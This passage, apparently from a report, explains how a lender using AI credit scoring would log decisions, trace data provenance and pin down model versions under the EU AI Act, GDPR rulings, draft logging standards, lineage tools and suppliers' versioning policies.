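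The Court also ruled that a company cannot rely on a blanket exception for trade secrets. If the company considers some of the information protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the customer may see.

To meet this standard, the lender would need records of this applicant's income figure, their credit file and the version of the scoring model it used. A general description of credit scoring would not show what the lender "actually applied" to this applicant. To work out whether a higher income would have changed the result, the lender would also need an archived copy of that model version to run again.

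Whether the ruling covers the loan depends on how the officer reviewed it. The decision was not fully automated if the officer really assessed the application, but a court might well treat the review as a formality if the officer confirmed every low score without looking. In December 2023, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A detailed record of the officer's review would therefore help determine which right the applicant has.

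The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes this distinction less important for borrowers. National rules implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They give consumers the right to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, and to have a person review the decision. The applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even if the officer's review was thorough.

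### The new dates

Published accounts give different adoption dates for Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. EUR-Lex's entry for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives 8 July as the date of signature, which is also the date in the official title. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force three days later.

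The regulation moved the start of the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring. The same requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19, 26 or 86.

Two changes may ease the duties of product makers but do not affect the lender. A new Article 2(13) allows the European Union to limit specific duties for AI in products, including logging and record-keeping, where sector law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The second change removes machinery from the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

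The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 11, 12, 18, 19, 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter and began to apply on 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is uncertain whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

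Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate compliance deadline of 2 August 2030. If the lender launched its system in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design, the logging duties might never apply to it. The loan case therefore assumes that the system went into service after the start date or that its design has changed significantly since then.

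A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. The supplier's replacement of the language model might count as one, depending on whether the lender had planned for such changes and how much the replacement affected compliance. Without a record of model versions, the lender might not know that the model had been replaced.

### What the draft logging standards add

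Two draft standards are meant to supply the detail missing from Article 12. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of AI logging, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, applies that material to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate and made under a 1991 cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN, a European standards body. The European draft cites the international one as a source of requirements and includes an annex that matches its clauses to the Act.

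iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page, from a seller of standards, reproduces part of the 2025 draft. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes;
- automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack, bias or model drift, which is a gradual change in performance;
- human oversight.

A log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. All of these fields are optional, and the provider chooses which events to log according to risk. According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

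VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists the content the draft would require. Most of it concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, together with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This would help an engineer investigating a crash more than it would help the applicant. The list also includes the triggers for user requests and their outcomes, which would be more useful to the applicant because they could also capture routine applications.

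The 2025 draft comes closer than any of the US and international frameworks to requiring a shared identifier for the 12 events. It requires logging functions to allow tracing between multiple events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The lender could easily meet all three conditions. The provider would also have to justify its choice of events and the accuracy of its timestamps in its technical documentation, and specify what happens if the log runs out of space. A lender that stored only the income figure, not the language model's whole reply, would have to explain why in writing.

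The European draft is more closely tied to the Act. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page, the draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs under this definition are primarily for the regulator and the provider. The lender could show that the correct version of the model scored the loan without showing that the income figure was right.

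Two other provisions would help the applicant more. The draft treats the absence of an expected change as an event. If the lender's process expects an officer to review every decline before the letter goes out, a missing review could count as an event to log. The draft also requires providers to consider whether the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible. If it is, they must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, even if that takes longer than the six-month minimum. A lender might decide that this rule does not apply because it can reopen a declined loan, but that would be harder to defend if the applicant had lost a home purchase in the meantime.

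At the start of December 2026, the catalogues still listed both standards as unpublished. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to Smith, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry also lists it at that stage. The *Artificial intelligence* entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, gives the title as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests an international edition dated 2026. National standards bodies could comment and vote on prEN 18229-1 from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026) page from Serbia's ISS. iTeh Standards expects the European version of prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and that of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027.

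The process could move faster because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the first one is positive. In that case, they leave comments from the first vote for the next version of the standard. By contrast, they adopted the Act's quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

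A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the text accurately reflects the law. Once the reference appears, companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they comply with the requirements it covers. The lender can use the drafts to design its logs now, but it cannot yet rely on them as proof of compliance.

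### More time, with few duties removed

Critics of the amending regulation object that it delays the duties without simplifying them. For logging, the text supports this criticism. A lender subject to these duties under the original Act must still build automatic logs, keep them for at least six months and hold its technical documentation for 10 years.

The documentation rules became somewhat lighter. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms known in the regulation as small mid-caps, may use a simplified form for the Annex IV documentation. The Commission will publish guidance with a template for the Article 72 monitoring plan, replacing the binding template in the original Act. The legislators wanted to give providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

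The European Union's main argument for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. It cites delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities, and argues that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. This is convincing for Article 12. Its text is already short, but a lender may struggle to know what an adequate log contains. A finished standard might help with that, but removing a clause would not have.

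The extra 16 months may still not be enough. If prEN 18229-1 appears at the end of May 2027, companies will have about six months before the rules apply, and the Commission must also complete its review in that time. The guidance on monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply. A lender that waits for both will have to add logging to a system it has already built, which usually costs more than including it from the start.

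The delay also weakens protection for borrowers, which the legislators did not address when they gave their reasons for it. Every credit scoring system that goes into service before 2 December 2027 can remain outside the Act until its design changes significantly. The postponement gave lenders 16 more months to launch such systems, and some may still be used to make decisions years later without the Act requiring anyone to keep a log.

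## Documenting where the data came from

Annex IV of the AI Act requires the lender to document the origin of its training data but does not prescribe a method. The loan case involves two sets of data: the table of past loans used to train the scoring model, and the applicant's payslip and credit file. The same five steps work for both.

1. Identify each source. For the training table, the lender names the systems that held the loans and repayments, the bureau that supplied credit histories, the date of each extract and the person responsible for it.
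2. Record the rights and conditions of use. The bureau's contract might allow the lender to assess applicants with its credit histories but not to train a model on them. Nothing in the data itself would reveal that restriction.
3. Fix the version. The lender saves a copy that nobody can overwrite and stores its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the content changes.
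4. Record every transformation. The lender keeps the code for each merge, filter and correction, with the time it ran and the number of rows before and after. A rule that deletes loans with no employer listed may sound harmless, but it could remove most self-employed borrowers.
5. Link the result to the model or answer that used it. The record for version 3 of the scoring model gives the hash of its training table, and the record of one applicant's score points to the stored payslip and credit file.

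The order of these steps matters. If the lender hashes the data only after cleaning it, it cannot later show what the cleaning removed. If it merges two sources before recording their conditions of use, it may no longer know which rows each condition covers.

### The W3C PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for such records. It describes provenance with three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity, such as a database query, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

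Seven relations connect the three types. A small graph for the lender's credit data uses all of them:

| Statement | Meaning in the loan case |
|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy(credit-file, fetch)` | The request to the bureau produced the lender's copy of the credit file |
| `wasAttributedTo(credit-file, credit-bureau)` | The bureau is responsible for the file |
| `wasAssociatedWith(fetch, ai-agent)` | The AI agent carried out the request |
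| `actedOnBehalfOf(ai-agent, lender)` | The AI agent worked for the lender, which keeps some of the responsibility |
| `used(scoring, credit-file)` | The scoring run read the credit file |
| `used(scoring, model-v3)` | The scoring run used version 3 of the model |
| `wasInformedBy(scoring, fetch)` | The scoring run used something that the request produced |
| `wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring)` | The scoring run produced the score |
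| `wasDerivedFrom(score, credit-file)` | The credit file influenced the score |
| `wasDerivedFrom(model-v3, training-table)` | Version 3 learned from the training table |

An investigator starts at the score and works backwards, either through the scoring run to the credit file and the bureau, or through the model to the training table.

The derivation statements are the hardest to justify. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Likewise, a credit file may list old addresses that the scoring model never reads. Software can automatically record that the scoring run opened the file, but someone has to know what the model does with a particular part of the file to claim that the score derives from that part. The standard sets no test for this.

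The lender also has to decide when a changed item becomes a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. If the bureau corrects the credit file a week after the decline, the lender should give the corrected file its own identifier. Otherwise the graph will link the score to a file that did not exist when the model ran.

PROV is general by design, which limits its use for exchanging records. The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework, which offers guidance on sharing data between fields, describes PROV as a framework that each field has to specialise. The lender and the bureau could both follow PROV and still need to agree on what "credit-file" covers.

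### Capturing lineage from running jobs

At ten statements per application, the lender would need 20,000 a day, so software has to write them. OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage while data-processing jobs run. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines three core types. A dataset is usually a table or a file. A job is a defined piece of work that reads or writes datasets, such as a script that rebuilds the training table every night. A run is one occurrence of a job and has a unique identifier. In PROV's terms, a run is an activity and a dataset is an entity. None of the core types represents a person, so the lender may have to record elsewhere who approved a change to the script.

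When the nightly script starts, the software running it sends a START event with the time, the job's name and the run's identifier. When the script finishes, the software sends a COMPLETE event. Either event can list the datasets the run read and wrote. A central system collects events from many tools and builds a graph from them, linking two jobs when one's output is the other's input. Optional attachments called facets add detail, such as the script's version, the text of a database query or the run that triggered this one.

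The version of a dataset is also a facet, available only if the storage system keeps versions. Without this facet, the event identifies the training table only by name and location, so the lender would know that a run on 3 March read the table of past loans, but not what the table contained that night. Automatic capture covers most of step 4, but the lender still needs the saved copies from step 3.

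### Tables and columns

Lineage can connect whole tables or individual columns. Table-level lineage is easier to collect, but it can produce false links, because OpenLineage by default treats every input of a job as a source of every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, describes a job with two input tables and two output tables, where each input supplies a different output. Table-level lineage would show four links, two of them false. Suppose the lender's nightly job uses past loans to write the training table and marketing contacts to write a mailing list. Table-level lineage would also link the marketing contacts to the training table, suggesting that marketing data went into the scoring model, and the lender might have to disprove this to a regulator.

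Column-level lineage records which input columns produced each output column. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* separates direct links, where the output value comes from the input column, from indirect links, where the input column affects the result without supplying any of it. If the lender divides monthly debt by monthly income, the debt ratio has a direct link to both columns. If the same query keeps only borrowers from certain postcodes, the output also has an indirect link to the postcode column. An auditor who looked only at the training table's columns would not see that postcodes had determined whose loans the model learned from.

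Some tools collect this detail with little effort from the user. According to OpenLineage's *Column-Level Lineage*, collection is on by default for Spark, a widely used data-processing engine. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes similar support in a database query engine. The format has a field showing whether a transformation obscured the original value, such as by replacing a name with a hash. But Presto currently always sets this field to "false", so the lender could not use it to check whether a query had hidden its customers' names.

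Data can also pass between programs without being written to a table. In the loan case, the AI agent may pass the credit file to the scoring model in memory, which OpenLineage's original design cannot record. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a newer option that lets a job list its actual links, including direct transfers between jobs. This facet overrides the older column facet when present. Obuchowski and colleagues call the design experimental and expect the transition to take years. Many tools will therefore keep sending the less precise events.

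Neither level of detail identifies individual rows. Column-level lineage can show that the debt ratio comes from the income column, but not that a particular applicant's ratio came from that applicant's payslip. To show that, the lender needs a record of the individual case, stored under the application's identifier.

### Datasheets, Croissant and the provenance standards

Lineage events seldom record why someone collected the data or what its owner permits. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed recording this in a datasheet, a document that covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Under composition, the lender might note that its table contains only people it accepted, because it has no repayment history for anyone it refused. Later users would then know that the model has learned little about applicants unlike the lender's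 past customers.

People read datasheets one at a time. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer who trains on many datasets would struggle to combine the datasheets into something usable, even if every one were thorough, which is rare.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for documenting datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published by the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator and publication date. It strongly recommends a hash for each file in a versioned dataset. Version 1.1, published on 29 January 2026, uses PROV's vocabulary to record the provenance of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so a developer can name the person who assigned each label. The format can also express conditions such as "non-commercial use only" in standard codes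 that a program can check before loading the data.

MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February, and the Open Data Institute counts over 800,000 on the hosting site Hugging Face alone. These counts measure how widely Croissant is used, but not whether the metadata is accurate, because a hosting site can generate it from a dataset's existing description, and any mistake in the description will carry over.

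The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) come from a group of large companies that buy, sell and share data. The standards cover eight subjects: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier. The alliance began with 25 use cases and cut 53 standards down to eight, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 19 members wrote version 1.0.0, released in July 2024. It also reported that a committee of the standards body OASIS would begin refining that version in April 2025.

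The lender could ask the bureau to fill in these fields with every delivery of credit histories. The entries on legal rights and privacy would be the most useful, since the data itself doesn't include this information. They would still be the bureau's own statements, so the lender would have to compare them with the contract.

### The 2023 audit of dataset licences

The best-known audit of such statements found many of them missing or wrong. Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models. For each dataset, they looked for a licence that its creators had applied to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They then compared their findings with the licences listed on three websites that developers commonly consult.

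| Website | No licence listed | Agreed with the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the review, about 31 per cent of the datasets still had no identifiable licence. The researchers attribute many of the overly permissive labels to contributors who mistook the code's licence for the data's.

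The last column counts a missing licence as more permissive than a restrictive one, so it is easy to misread. Of the 544 GitHub datasets in that column, 374 had no licence listed, although their creators had restricted their use. For the other 170, GitHub listed a licence allowing commercial use, but the auditors found either a restriction or no licence for the data. A careful developer would avoid the datasets with no listed licence, but would have no reason to doubt the licences listed for the rest.

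The audit describes fine-tuning data as of 2023, and the sites may have improved since. A measurement from 2026 instead covers the public summaries that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose models.

### What the EU's public summaries reveal

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the supplier of the lender's language model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The supplier names the large public datasets it used and describes its web crawlers and when they collected data. It lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. It also discloses whether it trained on data from people's use of its products, and which models on the market generated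 synthetic training data for it.

The summary need not identify individual works or the exact mix of sources. It gives the amount of text, images or other material only as one of three broad ranges. The supplier can describe private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public. The lender could learn from the summary whether the supplier trains on data from its own services, which is worth knowing before sending it payslips, but not whether the training data included a payslip in the format this applicant's employer uses.

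Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that they found only four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria, and the transparency scores ranged from 33 per cent for the Microsoft file to 93 per cent for Apertus, a Swiss model.

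A high score means the developer completed the template well, though outsiders may still learn little about the data. For example, Bria AI's summary scored 87 per cent, but Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details.

The search also took place before the EU could enforce the duty. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

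### Data supplied at answer time

The public summaries leave out the data a model receives while it operates, unless the model learns from it. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such data may significantly influence outputs, and it lets suppliers disclose the data voluntarily. In the loan case, only the lender can fully record what it sent to the language model.

The lender needs its own copy of the credit file it received, as well as a link to the source, because the source may change. The bureau updates its files, so the same request seven months later will probably return a different one. Dataset documentation does not solve this problem. For files that still receive updates, MLCommons advises against including a hash in the Croissant metadata, because the hash would soon stop matching the file.

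The record should also contain what the model received, which can differ from what the applicant uploaded. Software may lose a column when it converts a scanned payslip to text, or cut off a long document to fit a length limit. The lender should keep the uploaded file, the text or image that reached the model, and the complete prompt, including any standing instructions. If it kept only the upload, an investigator who saw a correct payslip and a wrong income figure might blame the model for a conversion error.

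Many systems also search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the lender's software retrieved a paragraph from an internal guide on whether overtime counts as income. The record should hold the exact text supplied, the document's identifier and version, the search query and the time. If someone rewrote the guide in the fourth month, a link alone would lead the investigator to a rule that was never in the prompt. It also helps to list the passages that the search found but the software left out of the prompt, since the correct rule may have been among them.

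A hash can confirm that a stored passage has not changed, but nobody can recover a lost passage from its hash. The lender therefore needs to keep both the passage and its hash. To save space, it can store each version of the guide once and refer to it by hash in the individual records.

### How the records break down

Someone has to update a spreadsheet of data sources after every change. When that person moves to another job, the entries may stop while the nightly data script keeps running. An outdated entry looks just like a current one, so the lapse can go unnoticed for months. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit, who co-chairs the OASIS committee on data provenance, lists automation among the requirements for responsible AI use. Until a team has automated its records, it can at least compare the date of the last entry with the date of the script's last run.

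Automatic capture misses whatever happens in tools that send no events. An analyst might export the training table, delete some unusual loans on a laptop and upload the result under a new name. The new table would appear in the graph with no inputs, and its hash could not link it to the original because the content has changed. To guard against this, the lender can refuse to train a model on any table that lacks a recorded origin.

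Merged data is harder to repair. If the lender combines loans from two companies it has bought and does not mark which rows came from which, it cannot remove one company's loans if the rights to them are disputed. Mahari and colleagues found that original sources often disappear after several rounds of repackaging, and their volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them. A source identifier on every row lets the lender find and remove the disputed loans, as long as the rows stay separate. Once the rows have been averaged or used to train a model, the lender has to go back to the saved inputs and recompute the averages or retrain the model.

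### Which data, but not how much

Even complete lineage does not measure how much each input influenced an output. A derivation statement in PROV means that one item affected another, without stating how much, and OpenLineage's labels describe the type of link but not its strength. If the training table holds 400,000 past loans, lineage connects each one to the applicant's score in the same way, although deleting any single loan would probably leave the score almost unchanged.

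Measuring how training data influenced a score requires an experiment. The lender can retrain the scoring model without the loans from one doubtful source and compare the applicant's score under both versions. This takes one training run, while testing every loan separately would require 400,000. The lender cannot do this for the hosted language model because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model.

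Experiments on the data supplied for one decision take much less computation. The lender can change the income figure, rerun the archived scoring model and see how far the score moves. The Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* said this kind of information might be enough for the customer. To test the effect of a retrieved passage, the lender can remove it from the prompt and repeat the call several times, since a language model's replies can vary even when the input stays the same. Both experiments need the recorded inputs and the original model.

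## Documenting which model and configuration produced an output

Before the lender can rerun the original model, it has to know what "the model" consisted of. Eight parts shape an output, and a change to any of them can alter the result:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, or the supplier's exact version name if the lender cannot see the weights;
- the fine-tuning history, meaning any further training on narrower data;
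- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions sent with every request;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- the safety filters that block or alter requests and replies;
- the tool definitions, which tell an agent what it can ask other software to do;
- the retrieval index, a searchable copy of the documents from which software adds passages to the prompt;
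- the surrounding code, which prepares the input and interprets the reply.

### Why a product name is not enough

Suppliers design some model names to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that OpenAI released `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and pointed it to a newer model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. If a log records only this name, the output could have come from any of four models. Google has similar names ending in "latest" and emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind one.

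A model's outputs can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a lender with 2,000 applications a day had started sending scanned payslips to GPT-6 Luna on its release date, the bug could have affected about 6,000 applications. The lender's logs would have shown the same model name before and after the fix, so it would have had to compare their timestamps with the changelog to tell which entries came before the fix.

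The system prompt can change separately from the weights, and a record of the weights alone would not show the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The model that answers is sometimes not the one the customer requested. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that the company may reroute requests it flags as risky cybersecurity work, and that its request logs show which model responded. Anthropic reruns some blocked requests on another Claude model and labels the reply with that model's name. A payslip should not trigger either system, but either could flag one by mistake. The lender should store both the model name it requested and the name in the reply. Google's switch between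 Gemini versions in October 2026 shows that even the name in the reply can be wrong.

### One identifier for each release

A model registry is a catalogue of an organisation's models and their versions. The lender can use one to give each approved combination of the eight parts a single release identifier.

1. List all the parts in a manifest, a file that gives each part's hash or, for a hosted model, the supplier's exact version name.
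2. Assign the manifest an identifier and never reuse it. A change of one word in the system prompt makes a new release.
3. Test that exact combination and attach the results.
4. Have a named person approve the release, and record the reasons, the permitted use and any conditions.
5. Set up the deployment software to install only approved releases and to record when each one starts and stops running.
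6. Have the running software write the release identifier into every event.

The sixth step can seem redundant, but it is needed because the dates from the fifth may not identify which release produced the decision. Companies often try a new release on a small share of cases first, so two releases may be running when the lender declines the loan.

The lender's manifests for its two models might contain the following:

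| Part | Scoring model, release `score-12` | Payslip reader, release `payslip-31` |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or version | Hash of the version 3 model file | Supplier's exact model name and the platform that hosts it |
| Training and fine-tuning | Training code, and hash of the training table | No fine-tuning by the lender; the supplier's published documentation for the rest |
| System prompt | None | Full text |
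| Sampling settings | None, because the same inputs always give the same score | Every setting in the request, or "supplier's default" where the lender has no choice |
| Safety filters | Limits that reject impossible input values | The lender's own checks, and whatever the supplier discloses about its filters |
| Tool definitions | None | None |
| Retrieval index | None | Versions of the internal income guide and its search index |
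| Surrounding code | Code that calculates the inputs, and the score below which it proposes a decline | Code that converts the payslip and takes the income figure from the reply |

The agent that fetches credit files needs its own release, with its tool definitions, prompt and model. Version 3 of the scoring model may appear in several releases. If the lender raised the minimum score from 600 to 620, the model file would stay the same, but an applicant scoring 610 would now get a proposed decline. An event that recorded only "version 3" would omit the change that caused the decline.

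`score-12` offers more certainty than `payslip-31` because it leads to files that the lender can run again. `payslip-31` leads to the lender's own prompt and code, but only to a name for everything on the supplier's side. If the supplier changes something but keeps the name, the identifier doesn't change. The lender therefore also needs to record the time of each call to the language model, the supplier's reference number for the reply and the model name that came back.

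### An audit trail for the model's life

A registry holds the state of each release, and an audit trail records how that release came about. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins with a hypothetical case similar to the lender's. A bank customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was running, with which prompt and settings, and who had approved it. In many organisations, this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

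The proposed solution is a single chronological record of events. Software adds an event when fine-tuning starts or ends, when an evaluation runs, and when someone deploys a model or changes its configuration. People add approvals, statements about matters such as licensing, and any waivers of normal controls, each with a responsible person, a reason and a scope. All events share a few core fields, including the time, the actor and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An organisation can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. Each event also contains a hash of the previous one, which helps expose later changes.

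Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is practical. A developer adds one component to a training script to record the training's progress, and approvers enter their reasons through a command-line tool. With these records, the lender could find out who approved `payslip-31`, which test results they relied on and what use they approved it for.

In the loan case, the lender would have to add an identifier for each application to connect the trail to the 12 events, because the design's core fields don't include one. The library stores hashes of requests and replies, with at most a short preview, to keep personal data out of the trail. The lender would therefore need to store the payslip and the full reply elsewhere, under stricter access rules.

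The evidence for the approach is still thin. The library shows that software can capture these events, but the scenarios are invented, and the researchers leave to future work how developers and auditors would use such a trail. They also acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If complaints rose the week after a prompt change, the trail would point to the change as a possible cause, but the lender would still have to test whether it was responsible.

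Part of the design could help with hosted models if the supplier agrees to participate. The supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model version and a few hashes, without revealing the entry. An auditor could later check whether the supplier's record matched the lender's.

### Model cards and bills of materials

The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an older and more descriptive approach. It is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as static, since someone typically compiles them by hand for a particular release. A warning in the card that the model reads handwriting poorly could help the person who approves `payslip-31`, but the card cannot show that the model read a particular payslip.

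A supplier's documents may also be incomplete or missing, as Blankvoort and colleagues found for the training summaries that EU law requires. Their search did not cover model cards, but the findings suggest that a customer should not rely on a supplier's documents to fill gaps in its own records.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. One CycloneDX example records a text-to-speech model's publisher, its version number and a "pedigree" that names the earlier model it came from and links to that model's card. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how an open-source community extended SPDX to cover AI.

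Some registries produce these lists automatically. According to *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, JFrog's registry collects whatever metadata the model's source provides and exports it in either format. Users with permission can edit some of the fields, so the lender should keep a copy of each export with the release it describes.

A bill of materials is most useful when a component turns out to be faulty. If researchers found a flaw in an open model, the lender could search its lists for every system built on that model. But the list is only its author's statement about what the system contains. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. The author can sign the list to show who issued it, but a signature doesn't ensure that the list is complete.

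### Signatures and build attestations

A signature can show that a model file has not changed since a known party signed it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a common specification for signing models in June 2025. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the method. Software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes and file paths in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

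The recipient also has to know who should have signed the model. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command that checks a signature requires the user to specify the expected signer's identity. If the lender's deployment software accepted a valid signature from anyone, an attacker could sign a substitute model and pass the check. The lender would therefore accept the scoring model only if its own training service had signed it.

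A signature does not show that the model is accurate or free of malicious code, since a publisher can sign a bad model. To show that the signed file produced a particular score, the lender also has to check the signature when it loads the model and record the file's hash in the scoring event. The tools are still maturing. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the specification, but the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software "alpha".

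A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, defines what such a statement should contain, including the system that built the file and the inputs it used. in-toto provides a common format, in which each statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean points out that model signatures, SLSA statements and bills of materials can all use this format, so one tool could check them together.

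In the loan case, the lender's training service could sign a statement that version 3 came from a particular training script and a training table with a particular hash. This would connect the scoring model to the data records, and nobody could later swap in a different table unnoticed. The statement is only as reliable as the training service, because an administrator who controlled the service could make it sign false statements. Even a true statement would not correct bias in the training table.

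Neither method helps much with the hosted language model, because the lender never receives the model file. The supplier could sign its files internally, but the lender would have no file to check against the signature. According to Sharif, no system in production signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. The lender has to rely on what the supplier tells it and on tests it runs itself.

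### What suppliers promise

Anthropic makes the clearest promise about fixed versions, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that changes to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It also excludes the short aliases for some models released before Claude 4.6, which point to the most recent dated version.

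Google is less definite. On a page that predates Gemini 4, it says that stable models "usually don't change".

A customer who buys access through a cloud company has to check a second set of rules. On Microsoft's Azure, a standard deployment can switch to each new default version automatically, switch only when its current version retires, or never switch, in which case it stops working when that version retires. If the lender had chosen the first option, its language model could change without anyone at the lender doing anything. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that customers have to move to a new model themselves, and that retirement dates on its Bedrock service may differ from the model developer's. The other two policies in the table below come from OpenAI's list of retirements and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

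| Supplier | What can change under the same name | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model behind `chat-latest`; bug fixes to existing models | Before retirement: 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly only 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic | 60 days before retirement |
| Google | The model behind "latest" names; stable models in unusual cases | 2 weeks before a "latest" name moves or a preview model retires |
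| Microsoft Azure | The model version, if the customer has chosen automatic upgrades | 2 weeks before a new version becomes the default |
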